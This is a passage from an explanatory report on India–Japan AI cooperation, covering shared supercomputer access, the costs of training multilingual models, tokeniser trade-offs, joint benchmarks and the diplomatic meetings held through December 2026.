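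Besides business matchmaking and internships, the two sides plan support for companies entering each other's markets and incentives for joint projects. They may also invite their AI safety institutes to joint webinars, according to the outline from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Webinars would involve much less cooperation than joint safety tests, but they would put the two institutes in contact.

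Access to computing could be the most valuable part. Jiji Press reported that Japan would let the Indian side use a supercomputer for AI development run by the research institute AIST, almost certainly ABCI. The published outline is vaguer, with a promise to support access to computing resources but no named machine.

How useful this is depends on how much computing time Indian developers get. Training a language model takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token, a short piece of text such as a word or part of one. A model with 30 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens therefore needs about 180 billion trillion calculations. A machine capable of a billion billion calculations a second, running at 40 per cent of that speed, would finish in about five days. Using a tenth of the machine would take more than seven weeks.

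An allocation of that size would be a serious contribution, but a few hours a week would support only small experiments. Neither government has published the number of hours, the price or the rules for choosing users. Japanese developers also want time on the machine, so the Indian share may well be modest.

### What the developers could share

Computing power is easy to share because a GPU works the same way for any language. The two countries' teams will find it harder to share training text, since a large collection of Japanese web pages does little to help a model answer in Odia or Assamese. Methods for collecting, cleaning and balancing text would be easier to share than the text itself.

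If one language has a thousand units of text and another has ten, using everything once makes the smaller language only 1 per cent of the training. Developers often reduce this imbalance by setting each language's share in proportion to the square root of its amount of text, which raises the smaller language to about 9 per cent. But if the total amount of training stays the same, the model then reads each of those ten units about nine times and may start to memorise them instead of learning the language.

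Adding new text is therefore better than repeating existing text. Developers can transcribe speech, scan books or translate material from a larger language, though translations can be stiff and unnatural. BharatGen's work on speech and documents should help. The raw material can be messy. According to NVIDIA, Sarvam's team had to process huge amounts of web text that mixed Hindi and English, as well as poor recordings from phone networks. Sarvam's early GPU clusters were also unreliable during month-long training runs. NVIDIA has an interest in describing problems that its products solve, but these problems are common, and Japanese engineers who have trained large models could probably give useful advice.

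Another natural subject is the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. A tokeniser designed mainly for English may keep "station" whole but break the Hindi or Japanese word for it into many small pieces. If a Hindi sentence takes three times as many tokens as its English equivalent, it costs about three times as much to process, and the model can handle only a third as much text at once.

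A developer can fix this by adding common Hindi or Japanese pieces to the tokeniser's vocabulary, but the model needs a row of numbers for every new token. With 4,096 numbers per row, 100,000 extra tokens add about 410 million parameters, which hardly matters in a model with 100 billion but is a large addition to one with 3 billion. Indian and Japanese teams face the same trade-off in different scripts, so they can compare methods even though they can't simply swap vocabularies.

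They could also build tests together. Translating an English test is cheap, but local experts need to write some of the questions and check the answers, because a question about American law doesn't suit Japanese or Indian users even in translation. Researchers can also search LLM-jp's open training text for the test questions, which they can't do with a model whose developer keeps that text secret. This check is useful because a high score shows memory rather than reasoning if the model was trained on the answers.

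### From August to early December

Official contacts continued after the summit, mostly outside the Dialogue. In August the two defence ministers agreed to set up a working group covering technology and industry as well as military operations, according to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Japan-India Joint Press Statement* (2026). Directors-general or joint secretaries, who hold about the same rank as the Dialogue's chairs, will head the group.

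On 29 September India's ambassador to Japan, Nagma Mallick, met Hideo Fuseida, who heads international affairs at Japan's communications ministry. They discussed possible further cooperation in communications, digital technology and AI, according to IANS's *India and Japan discuss potential for strengthening cooperation in communications, AI* (2026). The ministry is responsible for parts of JAI, but the meeting was not a session of the Dialogue, and the Indian embassy reported only an exchange of views.

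The foreign and defence ministers met in Tokyo on 19 November for the 2+2 talks that Modi and Takaichi had ordered in July. Hindustan Times reported that they agreed to deepen cooperation on AI. Open Magazine's *India-Japan Seek ‘Multipolar Asia’, Push Defence Cooperation and Maritime Security* (2026) focused instead on maritime security and a project to make Japanese naval antennas in India. MEA's summary mentioned cybersecurity and space but not AI, according to Free Press Journal's *India And Japan Deepen Defence, Economic And Technology Cooperation* (2026).

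MEA's summary of the separate talks between Jaishankar and Motegi during the same visit does mention AI. The two foreign ministers explored closer partnerships in AI and many other fields, including semiconductors, telecommunications and critical minerals. Hindustan Times may have combined the two meetings, or the four ministers may have discussed AI briefly. The reports contain no new AI project, budget or deadline.

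Japan is due to host the next round of the Dialogue, but neither side is reported to have announced it during Jaishankar's three days in Japan. The India page of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan lists a cricket match in September and a cybersecurity meeting with Australia and the United States in October, but no AI talks between mid-September and 17 November. As of 6 December 2026, there was no public sign of a second session or of a date for one.

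By December, the two governments were not clearly late in holding a second round. They had promised regular talks, not annual ones, and less than eight months had passed since the first round in Mumbai. About eighteen months passed between the first two rounds of their vice-ministerial dialogue on economic security, which has more senior participants and a more urgent agenda.
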